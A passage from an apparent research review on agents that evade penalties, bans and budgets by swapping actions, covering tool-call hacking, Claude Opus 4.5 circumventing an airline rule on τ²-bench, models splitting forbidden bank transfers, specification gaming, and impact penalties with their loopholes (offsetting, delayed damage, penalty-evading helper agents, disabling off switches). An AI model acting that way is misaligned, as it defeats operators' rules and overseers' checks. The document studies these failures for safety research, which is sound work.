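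Search tools make pointless calls harder to detect, because a model can retrieve a document and then answer from memory as if it had read it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this "tool-call hacking" and describe two signs of it: the agent settles on a narrow set of tools, or its reasoning doesn't change when the retrieved content does. They blame rewards that check only whether calls are formatted correctly and the final answer is right.

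In their alternative, the agent must say after each result whether it was helpful and cite the passages that helped. During training, they replace some cited passages with unrelated text and reward the agent if it becomes less likely to call the result helpful. If the agent had called a result unhelpful, they insert a passage that looks relevant and reward the agent if it becomes more likely to call the result helpful. A separate judge scores whether the cited evidence supports the final answer.

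The resulting agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, compared with 61.7% for an agent with the same tools and the usual reward. On 2Wiki the figures were 78.0% and 67.4%. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the first agent's score on a set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, while the score of an agent trained with the usual reward fell further, from 38.9 to 31.8.

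This method gets closer to what the designer wants than rewarding or penalizing the number of calls, but it has limitations. Replacing a passage tests the agent's claim that the passage helped, which may differ from how much the passage influenced the answer. The passages inserted to look relevant need not be true, so the agent earns part of its reward for being receptive to plausible text. A narrow choice of tools is also weak evidence of hacking by itself, since one tool may be the best for most questions.

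### Do penalties on calls lead to bundling?

None of these training studies shows that a penalty per call makes an agent pack more into each call, though it should encourage this. CodeVision comes closest. It penalizes extra turns, but a program uses one turn however many operations it contains, so a model could try three rotations in a single turn. The trained model did combine operations, and in one case it brightened, sharpened, cropped and rotated an image and raised its contrast, all at once. But Guo and colleagues present this as efficiency and don't compare how much the model combined operations with and without the penalty.

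In a milder example, a model trained with OTC-PO replaced several vague searches with a single, more informative query. If the designer wants to save on search fees, this is a real saving, as is merging two redundant calls, which CARE-PO encourages. Bundling would count as reclassification if the single call cost as much, or did as much damage, as all the calls it replaced.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, penalizing each program in one run and each operation in the other. If the model penalized per program wrote programs with more operations but used as much total computation as the other, the penalty would have changed only how it grouped its operations into programs.

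## Do agents reclassify actions that a written rule forbids?

Designers can also restrict an agent by writing into its prompt what it may not do. Such a ban works like a very high penalty on one type of action, and an agent can escape it in the same way, by reclassifying what it does.

In most of the cases so far, training reinforced a substitute action because it scored better. Here the rule is in the agent's prompt, and the agent hasn't been trained against it, so if it gets around the ban, the cause may be different. Earlier training may have reinforced finishing the task too strongly, or the rule may actually permit what the agent did.

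### Changing a ticket that the rules say is fixed

The best-known case comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark from the AI company Sierra in which one language model plays a customer service agent and another plays the customer. In the airline tasks, the agent gets tools for booking, changing and cancelling flights, and a rulebook that forbids modifying flights on a basic economy ticket.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 describes two ways the model got around this ban. In some conversations it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a modification. In others it used a rule that lets any passenger change cabin. It upgraded the ticket to a higher class, which made flight changes permissible, and then changed the flights. It could move the passenger back to the cheaper cabin afterwards.

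Anthropic saw several versions of the model use these workarounds without being told to look for them. In its written reasoning, the model called one customer's situation "heartbreaking" because of a death in the family, and Anthropic thinks empathy drove the behaviour. The workarounds lowered the model's score because the graders expected it to refuse, so this was not reward hacking on the test itself, although earlier training may have rewarded the model for finding ways to help.

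Anthropic also ran the models on a corrected version of the tasks:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and the grading, so the increases don't measure how often the models used loopholes. Opus 4.1 gained nearly as much as Opus 4.5 (14.9 percentage points versus 17.7), but Anthropic describes the loopholes only in Opus 4.5. It doesn't say how many conversations involved a loophole.

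### Good service or a breach of the rule?

Anthropic calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, and says the benchmark marked it as a failure only because nobody had anticipated it. The company adds that clever paths around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. In the system card, Anthropic says the same route leads to an outcome that the rule was designed to prevent, and sees a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

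These verdicts differ on the third condition for reclassification, that the harm behind the rule remains. An airline presumably bans changes to its cheapest tickets to charge more for flexible ones. If so, a customer who pays to upgrade has bought the flexibility, and the airline loses nothing. But if the model then moves the customer back to basic economy and the airline refunds the difference, the customer has changed flights at the basic economy price, so this version meets all three conditions.

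Cancelling and rebooking is harder to defend. The rulebook allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. If none of these applies, a model that cancels anyway seems to have broken a second rule rather than found a way around the first. However, Cao (2026) points out in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that the list might govern only refunds, because the rulebook elsewhere describes insurance as a way to get one. On that reading, a customer is allowed to give up the old fare and buy a new ticket, which would leave the airline better off.

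The original version of the airline rulebook, reproduced in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), also forbids the agent from offering procedures that neither the user nor the tools provided. Whichever route the model takes, it arguably breaks this rule if it suggests an upgrade to a customer who hadn't thought of it.

### An answer key that contradicts itself

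The benchmark's grading can't settle the dispute because it is inconsistent. Cao found that the answer key for task 32 requires the agent to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights. The key for task 45 requires the agent to refuse, although the same rules apply. The disputed sentence lets every passenger "change cabin without changing the flights". This could mean that passengers may change cabin only if they keep their flights, or just that they don't have to change flights to change cabin.

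Cao tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on each task four times. In task 32, all three considered upgrading the cabin so that the flights could be changed. GPT-5 and Mistral treated this as permitted, but Kimi argued that the ban on changes would still apply after the upgrade. Only one of the 12 runs passed. In three of the 11 failed runs, the model upgraded the cabin and changed the flights in a single call, and the run failed even though the final booking matched the answer key.

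In task 45, GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the upgrade route once and failed the task as a result, so Opus 4.5 was not unusual in finding this loophole. Kimi had rejected the same route in task 32, so its behavior looks more like uncertainty about what the rule meant than a consistent effort to evade it.

The grader also penalizes any unexpected change to the database, even one the rules allow. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) illustrates this problem with another run of task 45. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change the customer's ticket, then offered to sell a separate ticket for $186. The customer accepted, but the simulated conversation ended before GPT-5 could book it, and the run passed. If GPT-5 had made the booking, the run would have failed, even though the rules allow new bookings and a customer who pays for a second ticket has not evaded the ban on changing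 the first.

Between 27 and 78% of successful runs still contained at least one violation, depending on the model and on whether the tasks involved an airline or a shop. The violations included misstating a rule and giving the customer false information. A language model identified the violations. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline cases by hand and agreed with about 95% of its judgments.

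Other audits found faults in the airline tasks. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking rules, and Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original tasks. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well models follow rules.

Sierra's later release, *𝜏³-Bench*, includes corrections from an audit by Amazon and from outside contributors, including Anthropic. According to Cao, the corrections left the rulebook unchanged. The customer in task 32 now asks for the upgrade and the one in task 45 refuses it, so each task has a clear answer. But the rulebook still doesn't settle whether an agent may suggest this route to other customers.

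### Rules about methods and rules about outcomes

When Anthropic changed the rule to make clear that the airline wanted to prevent any path to a modification, even an indirect one, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic concludes that companies should word their rules precisely, especially when they want to prevent an outcome rather than a particular method.

Cao proposes adding a sentence for each known workaround. One would tell the agent not to suggest a cabin upgrade as a step towards a forbidden change unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and another would do the same for cancelling and rebooking. Like the penalties that name deletion and overwriting in the disk example, these sentences cover only the workarounds that somebody has listed.

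A rule about the outcome avoids that gap, but to define the outcome, the airline has to decide what it is trying to protect. Suppose it forbids anything that lets a basic economy customer fly on a different date. Taken literally, this would stop the agent from selling that customer a second ticket. The airline could instead forbid using the value of the old ticket towards a different flight. This would allow the second sale, but it would also rule out the paid upgrade, which the airline might welcome.

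An outcome rule also requires the agent to recognise when several permitted steps together produce a forbidden outcome. Opus 4.5 could presumably do this, since it had planned such sequences. A weaker model might follow a list of forbidden methods more reliably than an outcome rule.

The evidence for either kind of rule is limited. Anthropic reports that its wording worked but doesn't give the wording or the number of test runs, and Cao proposes the extra sentences without testing them. Still, Anthropic's result suggests that the model was trying to obey the rule all along, while reading it in the customer's favour. An agent determined to change the flights would probably have looked for a third route instead of stopping once the rule was clear, like the AI in Yudkowsky's story that moved from one drug to the next.

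Designers can also rely less on a rule's wording by building the rule into the tools. In the benchmark's online shop, Cao found two ambiguous rules, but no model could exploit them because the tools reject further changes once the agent has modified an order. The airline's tools don't check whether a customer is entitled to cancel, so the agent has to apply that rule itself. Cao suggests a loophole needs both an unclear rule and a tool that permits the action. But the airline's rules are also more complicated than the shop's, so comparing the two can't show how much the tools matter.

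### Splitting a bank transfer

Agents sometimes use a workaround even when a written rule forbids it. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank whose rules limited each transaction to $1,000 and explicitly prohibited splitting a payment to get under the limit.

The researchers tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, on 250 prompts. Some prompts plainly requested a transfer. Others described it as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic first, invoked someone's authority or presented an emergency. Each model answered every prompt in three settings: without tools, with a transfer tool that carried out forbidden payments, and with one that blocked them, for a total of 1,500 scenarios.

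| Type of request | Llama 3.1, violations with tools | Mistral 7B, violations with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Invoking authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

These rates cover all prohibited transfers, completed or attempted. A single payment of $2,000 counts, although a model that sends one has ignored the limit rather than evaded it. The study doesn't report how many violations involved splitting.

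The evidence for splitting is one illustrative example. The prompt asked for a $2,000 transfer and called it an internal correction. Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit. With the tool that allowed violations, it announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice. With the tool that blocked violations, it tried to send $2,000 at once.

The example is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues used the same prompt in every setting and turned off random sampling, so the model's first call should have been the same with either tool. At most, the example shows that a model can split a payment when the rules forbid it, not that models often do.

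The bank case also differs from the airline case, in which Opus 4.5 looked for a route that it could describe as permitted. Two payments of $1,000 would pass a check on the size of each transaction, but the bank's written rules named splitting as a violation, so the model replaced one forbidden action with another. It may simply have failed to apply a rule that it had read.

A model that refused to break the rules in conversation could still break them when it acted. Llama 3.1 never recommended a violation when it had no tools, but committed many when it had them. Mistral's written answers broke the rules in up to 18% of cases for some types of request.

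### Which models are more likely to exploit a gap?

The airline and bank studies cover too few models and rules to show what makes this behaviour more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides broader evidence, but on a broader question. In each of its eight settings, a model can score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, a sales agent that has missed its quota can reach it by logging invalid sales, such as a colleague's. This is close to only relabelling, because the agent records an invalid sale as its own valid one. Most of the other settings have no restriction that the model could evade by switching actions.

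The leading models in the study, all from 2025, each exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

Training seems to affect how often models exploit the settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model exploited the settings more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding tasks and by 43% in the others. This fits the idea that training on tasks with automatic checks makes a model more likely to satisfy the check by any available means. But some of the models without this training were too weak to complete the more complicated tasks, so part of the increase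 may reflect greater ability.

Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models tested this way exploited the settings more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. For every model, though, more reasoning reduced exploitation in at least one setting.

The closest thing to a written ban in the study is an instruction not to use the specific exploit in each setting, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. This instruction lowered the rate of exploitation for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely exploited the settings without it. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding settings.

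One possible reason is that the instruction in the coding settings banned a method, while the researchers counted any program that passed a deliberately faulty test. A model could avoid what it regarded as hard-coding and still pass the test in some other unintended way. That would be reclassification, but the overall rates don't show whether models did this or ignored the instruction.

In the three settings with an impossible task, the researchers told models that they could skip the task or stop. Exploitation fell sharply in models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed level or rose slightly in the rest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect explicit bans to work less well in real use, because designers rarely know all the possible exploits in advance.

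## Do impact penalties prevent reclassification?

An impact penalty penalizes an agent for how much it changes the world, or how much it changes what it can still do, regardless of which action it used. Deleting a file and overwriting it get the same penalty if they leave the disk in the same condition. The designer therefore doesn't have to think of every substitute action in advance, but the agent may still find a way to make the same damage count as a smaller change.

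Researchers developed these penalties to prevent side effects, and the penalties' resistance to reclassification is a by-product. Side effects are damage that the task doesn't require and the reward doesn't account for, such as a vase broken on the way across a room.

### The same charge under any name

Suppose the disk agent has an auxiliary task of answering questions about last year's accounts, though it never has to carry the task out. It could earn 5 points at this task with the old files and 3 points without their contents. Deleting the files lowers this attainable value from 5 to 3, so the penalty is 2. The penalty is also 2 if the agent overwrites the files, runs a script that destroys them all at once, or deletes them with a renamed command. Compressing the files might lower the value only to 4.8, because the agent would have to unpack them before answering, so the penalty would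 be 0.2.

With the earlier rewards of 10 points for deleting and 7 for compressing, the agent switches to compressing once the penalty exceeds about 1.7 points per unit of change.

Splitting the action into steps doesn't help the agent either. If it destroys half the files and then the other half, the attainable value falls from 5 to 4 and then from 4 to 3, and the two penalties of 1 add up to 2. But almost every action changes something slightly, so a designer might exempt small changes. If changes below 1.5 per step are exempt, the agent can destroy all the files in two steps with no penalty.

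### Three ways to measure a change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate an impact penalty into a baseline state, which is what the agent's situation is compared with, and a measure of the distance from it. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − β × d(s; s′),

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them and β sets the weight of the penalty.

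Their own measure, relative reachability, counts the situations that the agent can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly:

d(s; s′) = the average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. It equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route from s to x and γ is between 0 and 1, or exactly 1 if only permanent losses should count. If there is no route, R is zero. When chance affects the outcome, R is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve. The "max" means that the agent is penalized for losses of reachability but not for gains.

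Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reachable states with auxiliary rewards, like the one for questions about the accounts:

penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here a is the agent's action, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could expect to earn under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Later rewards count for less. The agent trains on

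R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s),

where R is the task reward, λ is the weight and scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). This penalty covers gains as well as losses, because an agent that prevents people from switching it off gains ability, and the designers want to discourage that.

The third method is a bonus for keeping options open. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reason that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do another task in the same place afterwards. The bonus is

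β × D(s) × the sum over i of F(i) × Vᵢ(s, s′),

with Vᵢ(s, s′) = the expected value of γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)).

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to reach that task's goal from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. The baseline s′ is the state the agent would have reached by following a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. Because of the "max", the agent earns nothing extra for making a future task easier than it would have been by default. Where chance plays no role, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

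None of these formulas contains the name of an action, but each depends on a choice of baseline and of which states, rewards or future tasks to count.

### Results in grid worlds

In one of the 2018 experiments, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. The reward covers only the goal and the number of steps. The agent pushed the box into the corner when it had no impact penalty, but nearly always took the longer route under a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty.

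A simpler penalty, for making the baseline state hard to reach, failed in this world. Both routes make the starting position unreachable and so incur the maximum penalty of 1, which left the agent no reason to take the longer one. Once a task requires one irreversible change, further damage adds nothing to the penalty. An agent could exploit this by doing other damage alongside a change it has to make anyway.

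Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight β for each penalty by checking which value produced the best behavior, as measured by a hidden score. The results therefore show what each penalty can achieve after its weight has been tuned using that score.

Turner and colleagues compared variants of their method in five small worlds. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The 30 auxiliary rewards were chosen at random. An agent failed if it pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person, disabled its off switch, rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stopped a pallet on its way to someone.

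| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, without looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
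| Same, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Relative reachability probably failed two of the five tests because its settings counted only losses and used a baseline in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their settings.

Surprisingly, random auxiliary rewards worked, and five were enough in the crate world. They probably worked because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. This matters for reclassification because the designer doesn't have to guess which goal a substitute action will harm.

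The future-tasks bonus also did well when calculated exactly. In two puzzles, the agent had to collect coins without pushing boxes into places from which it couldn't retrieve them. With the exact bonus, the agent caused no side effects in the puzzle with two boxes, but the calculation ran out of memory in the puzzle with three. A neural network could estimate the bonus in both puzzles, but the agent then caused an average of 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and 1.04 with three, compared with 2 and 3 without the bonus.

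None of these experiments compares an impact penalty with a penalty on a named action when the agent can substitute another action, so the evidence that impact penalties resist reclassification is indirect.

### Results in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells. Some patterns are fragile, and small disturbances can spread. Wainwright and Eckersley thought at the time that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large and changeable.

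Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, addressed the challenge with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected images of what it saw. They trained a network to compress each image into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do at this reward. It then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty weight that rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

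The task reward was based on gray or red cells, depending on the task. A separate score, which the agent never received, measured how much it disturbed the green cells. The table compares the penalized agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Disturbance, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create gray cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
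| Create gray cells, with random sources of new cells | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent in SafeLife can harm a green pattern by destroying its cells or just by moving next to it, because no cell next to the agent can come to life or die. A penalty on the "destroy" action would miss the second kind of harm. The impact penalty was not defined in terms of that action or the green cells, yet it reduced the total disturbance in every task. This is the best evidence among these experiments that such a penalty can cover several ways of causing the same damage, although the researchers didn't measure each one separately.

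Penalizing every cell that differed from its initial state protected green cells better than the attainable utility penalty did in two of the tasks where little changed on its own, but the agent earned less reward. In tasks with random sources of new cells, the agent usually earned none.

Several results remain unexplained, including why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, the opposite of what happened in the small worlds. The researchers tested agents only in their training environments, except in a follow-up on the easiest task.

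### What counts as doing nothing?

An agent can reduce its measured impact by exploiting the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. In one of the 2018 worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents trained with this baseline and either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt, because otherwise the customer would eat it and the starting state couldn't be restored.

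Measuring impact against what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another, called offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and adds a penalty at every later step. The agent can avoid these later penalties by taking the vase off, collecting the points, and putting the vase back on the belt to break. Agents trained with the discounted form of relative reachability did this.

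This baseline also rewards waiting. If destroying the files creates a deviation of 2 and an episode lasts 20 steps, the agent loses 40 points for destroying them at the first step but only 2 for destroying them at the last.

The attainable-utility formula avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized for each change once, when it causes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. With this stepwise baseline, every penalty in the 2018 study passed the vase test.

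However, some offsetting is desirable. In an example from the future-tasks paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, leaving the door open counts as doing nothing, so the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a baseline in which the agent never acted. To stop the agent from undoing its own task, they suggest rewarding it in every state where the task is complete, for example for as long as the rescued vase is intact.

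Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this proposal. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects in those states. Many tasks have no clear end. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from other changes, which it may reverse. They outline this only for tasks with a definite goal and conclude that offsetting is unsolved.

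Any penalty measured against doing nothing also exempts harm by omission. If the disk agent is supposed to renew the files' protection but lets it lapse, the nightly clean-up erases them and the agent incurs no penalty, because the same thing would have happened if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues defend the exemption by arguing that the agent doesn't cause what happens by default. That is reasonable for a robot passing a stranger's vase, but less so for an agent whose job is to prevent the harm.

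The exemption is even wider when the agent has to act constantly to keep things safe. If it is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee on the seats adds little or no damage compared with a crash, so the agent can spill it without penalty. A designer could replace "doing nothing" with a safe default such as following the road, but would have to write that policy for each kind of task. Lindner and colleagues call this an open problem too.

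### Delayed damage

The temporary folder from the earlier example shows how delay can defeat a stepwise baseline. After moving the files there, the agent could still retrieve them for the auxiliary task, so the attainable value stays close to 5 and the penalty is almost zero. By the time the system erases the files overnight, their loss is the default outcome, so it adds no penalty either.

The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing for a while, and compare this with doing nothing from the outset. If the simulation runs past midnight, the attainable values in the two cases are 3 and 5, so the agent receives a penalty of 2 for moving the files.

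Turner and colleagues show how large the difference can be. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step the agent stays switched on, with γ = 0.996. The agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables the off switch. While it still has time to disable the switch later, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. Comparing the action with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), or 250. This explains why the version that didn't look ahead failed the off-switch test.

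The remedy works only if the simulation is accurate and runs far enough ahead. Krakovna and colleagues note that comparing the two futures at a single moment misses anything that happens later, so their formula adds up the differences over all future steps, with less weight on later ones. This requires a model that includes the nightly clean-up. Simulating inaction can also make harmless plans look dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent is simulated as doing nothing after it jumps, it can't prepare to land. They recommend simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

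### Does splitting ever pay?

Without an exemption for small changes, the penalties for a series of losses add up to the penalty for the total loss. This is slightly inexact for attainable utility preservation, which divides each change by what the agent could have attained by doing nothing. Lowering the value from 5 to 3 in one step gives a penalty of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40, while two equal steps give 1 ÷ 5 + 1 ÷ 4 = 0.45, so splitting the loss increases the penalty.

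The opposite holds for gains. Raising a value from 3 to 5 in one step incurs a penalty of 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, but doing it in two steps incurs 1 ÷ 3 + 1 ÷ 4 = 0.58, and the total approaches 0.51 as the steps get smaller. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty by up to about a quarter by gaining ability gradually. This flaw is minor compared with that of a threshold, which would let the agent gain any amount of ability without penalty.

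### Acting through a helper

A harder problem is that attainable utility measures what the agent itself could do, so a second agent with its own instructions can change the world without changing that measure. Suppose the disk agent launches a helper program that moves the accounts to a place only the helper can reach. The helper will supply them if the disk agent starts the auxiliary task. The disk agent could still earn 5 points at that task, so it receives no penalty, even though their owner has lost the accounts.

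Writers on AI alignment have worked out a general version of this strategy, in which the agent programs the helper to watch what the agent does. If the agent starts to pursue an auxiliary reward, the helper assists or obstructs it just enough that the agent earns what it would have earned without a helper. Otherwise, the helper pursues the main task by any means. Building such a helper incurs no penalty because it leaves every attainable value unchanged. The agent can then do nothing, without penalty under the stepwise baseline.

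Proposed replies include the following:

- Simulating the future helps somewhat. If the simulation assumes that the agent does nothing, and the agent really does nothing, the helper can't tell the simulated case from the real one, so it has to keep the auxiliary values steady in both.
- A baseline of never having acted continues to apply after the agent stops acting. It still works against losses of ability, so relative reachability holds up fairly well. A helper can get around most of the penalty on gains.
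- The designer could use the agent's own task as the auxiliary reward, so that the agent pays for becoming better at what it is trying to do. This closes one gap, but the penalty no longer protects things that are irrelevant to the task, like a vase, and doing nothing is still free once the helper exists.
- The designer could count what the helper can do as well. This requires a definition of a helper, which is difficult because a boulder that the agent sets rolling can serve the same purpose as a robot. If the definition also covered people, the agent would pay whenever it made someone more capable.

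The strategy is hard to carry out because the agent must be able to build a helper and program its responses precisely. In the supporting examples, which are imaginary grid worlds, a person designed the helper, and none of the experiments described above gave an agent the means to build one. The examples show that the formula has a gap, but they don't show that trained agents are likely to find it.

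### Large changes and harmful changes

An impact penalty treats the size of a change as a sign of harm, but a small change can do more harm than a large one. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. One reaction releases 10 kilograms of toxic waste, while another makes the same amount of product and releases 30 kilograms of oxygen. The agent will choose the toxic reaction at any positive penalty weight, unless the weight is so high that the agent shuts down the plant. This is also reclassification, but with a different boundary. The agent replaces a large, harmless change with a small, harmful one because the penalty depends only on mass.

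A designer who uses attainable utility can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect the difference between toxic waste and oxygen, such as one for keeping the river clean. But the designer then faces the original task of listing what matters. Random rewards avoid the need for a list, but they don't guarantee that toxic waste will count for more than oxygen. They may also discourage beneficial changes. If the plant's agent found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, a penalty on all change would give it a reason not to use it.

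The penalty's weight, λ, is also hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' small worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and all auxiliary rewards, so the agent received 1 − λ for finishing and never finished when λ was above 1. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

Designers commonly set the penalty weight by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm. The range is especially narrow where small actions have large, unpredictable effects, because almost anything the agent does then counts as a big change. The problem is worse with a more capable agent, because it can predict more of those effects.

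### Impact penalties for language models

Researchers have rarely applied impact penalties to language-model agents. The number of possible states is enormous, and it is unclear how to calculate how well such an agent could perform other tasks.

The closest recent attempt, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), replaces attainable values with scores from other models. Several smaller models score each action an agent is considering, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between these scores and the scores for a cautious default action. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls otherwise, so that violations settle near a rate the designer has chosen.

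The test used *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure in which some actions involve lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of a smaller model judged them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default action was the one with the fewest ethical violations.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
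| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no apparent loss of reward, while the strictest erased most of the agent's gain over always playing safe. But this version loses part of the appeal of impact penalties, because the judges score a written description of an action, and its wording could affect the penalty. In this game the agent chose from a fixed list of about five actions, so it could not describe a harmful one in more favorable terms.

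## Do action budgets work better than prices?

A budget sets a hard limit on the actions it counts, which a penalty can't do, but it is no better at preventing reclassification. An agent that is running out of budget has the same reason to look for an uncounted substitute as an agent that is penalized for every action. The substitute it looks for depends on the unit the designer counts in.

### Every budget implies a price

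The standard model of a budget is the constrained Markov decision process. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), describes it as an ordinary decision process with several reward functions, one of which the agent maximizes while the others restrict what it may do. With a single budget, the problem is to

maximize return(π) subject to cost(π) ≤ budget,

where π is the policy, return(π) is its expected total reward and cost(π) is the expected number of charged actions.

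A common way to solve this is to move the limit into the objective. The new objective, known as the Lagrangian, is

return(π) − λ × (cost(π) − budget),

where λ is zero or positive. For any fixed λ, the part that contains the budget is a constant and doesn't affect the agent's choice. What remains is the return minus λ for each charged action, which is a per-action penalty. The solver's job is to find the λ at which a best policy just meets the budget.

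For example, the disk agent earns 10 points for deleting files, 9 for overwriting them and 7 for compressing them. If the designer allows it to delete files in at most 20% of its tasks, its best policy is to delete in 20% and overwrite in the other 80%. This policy averages 9.2 points and destroys the files every time. It is also one of the best policies under a penalty of 1 point per deletion, because deleting and overwriting then both earn 9 points and compressing still earns 7. The penalty equals what the agent gains from each extra deletion it is allowed, since raising the limit from 20% to 21% would raise its average by 0.01 points.

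A matching price exists because a policy's expected return and its expected number of charged actions both depend linearly on how often it takes each action in each state. An agent that picks at random between two policies can therefore achieve any weighted average of their results. This means that the curve of best possible return against budget never gets steeper as the budget grows. The matching price, λ, is the slope of a straight line that touches the curve at the chosen budget without crossing it. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) treats the budgeted problem and its pricing counterpart as a pair of linear programs and proves that their optimal values are equal.

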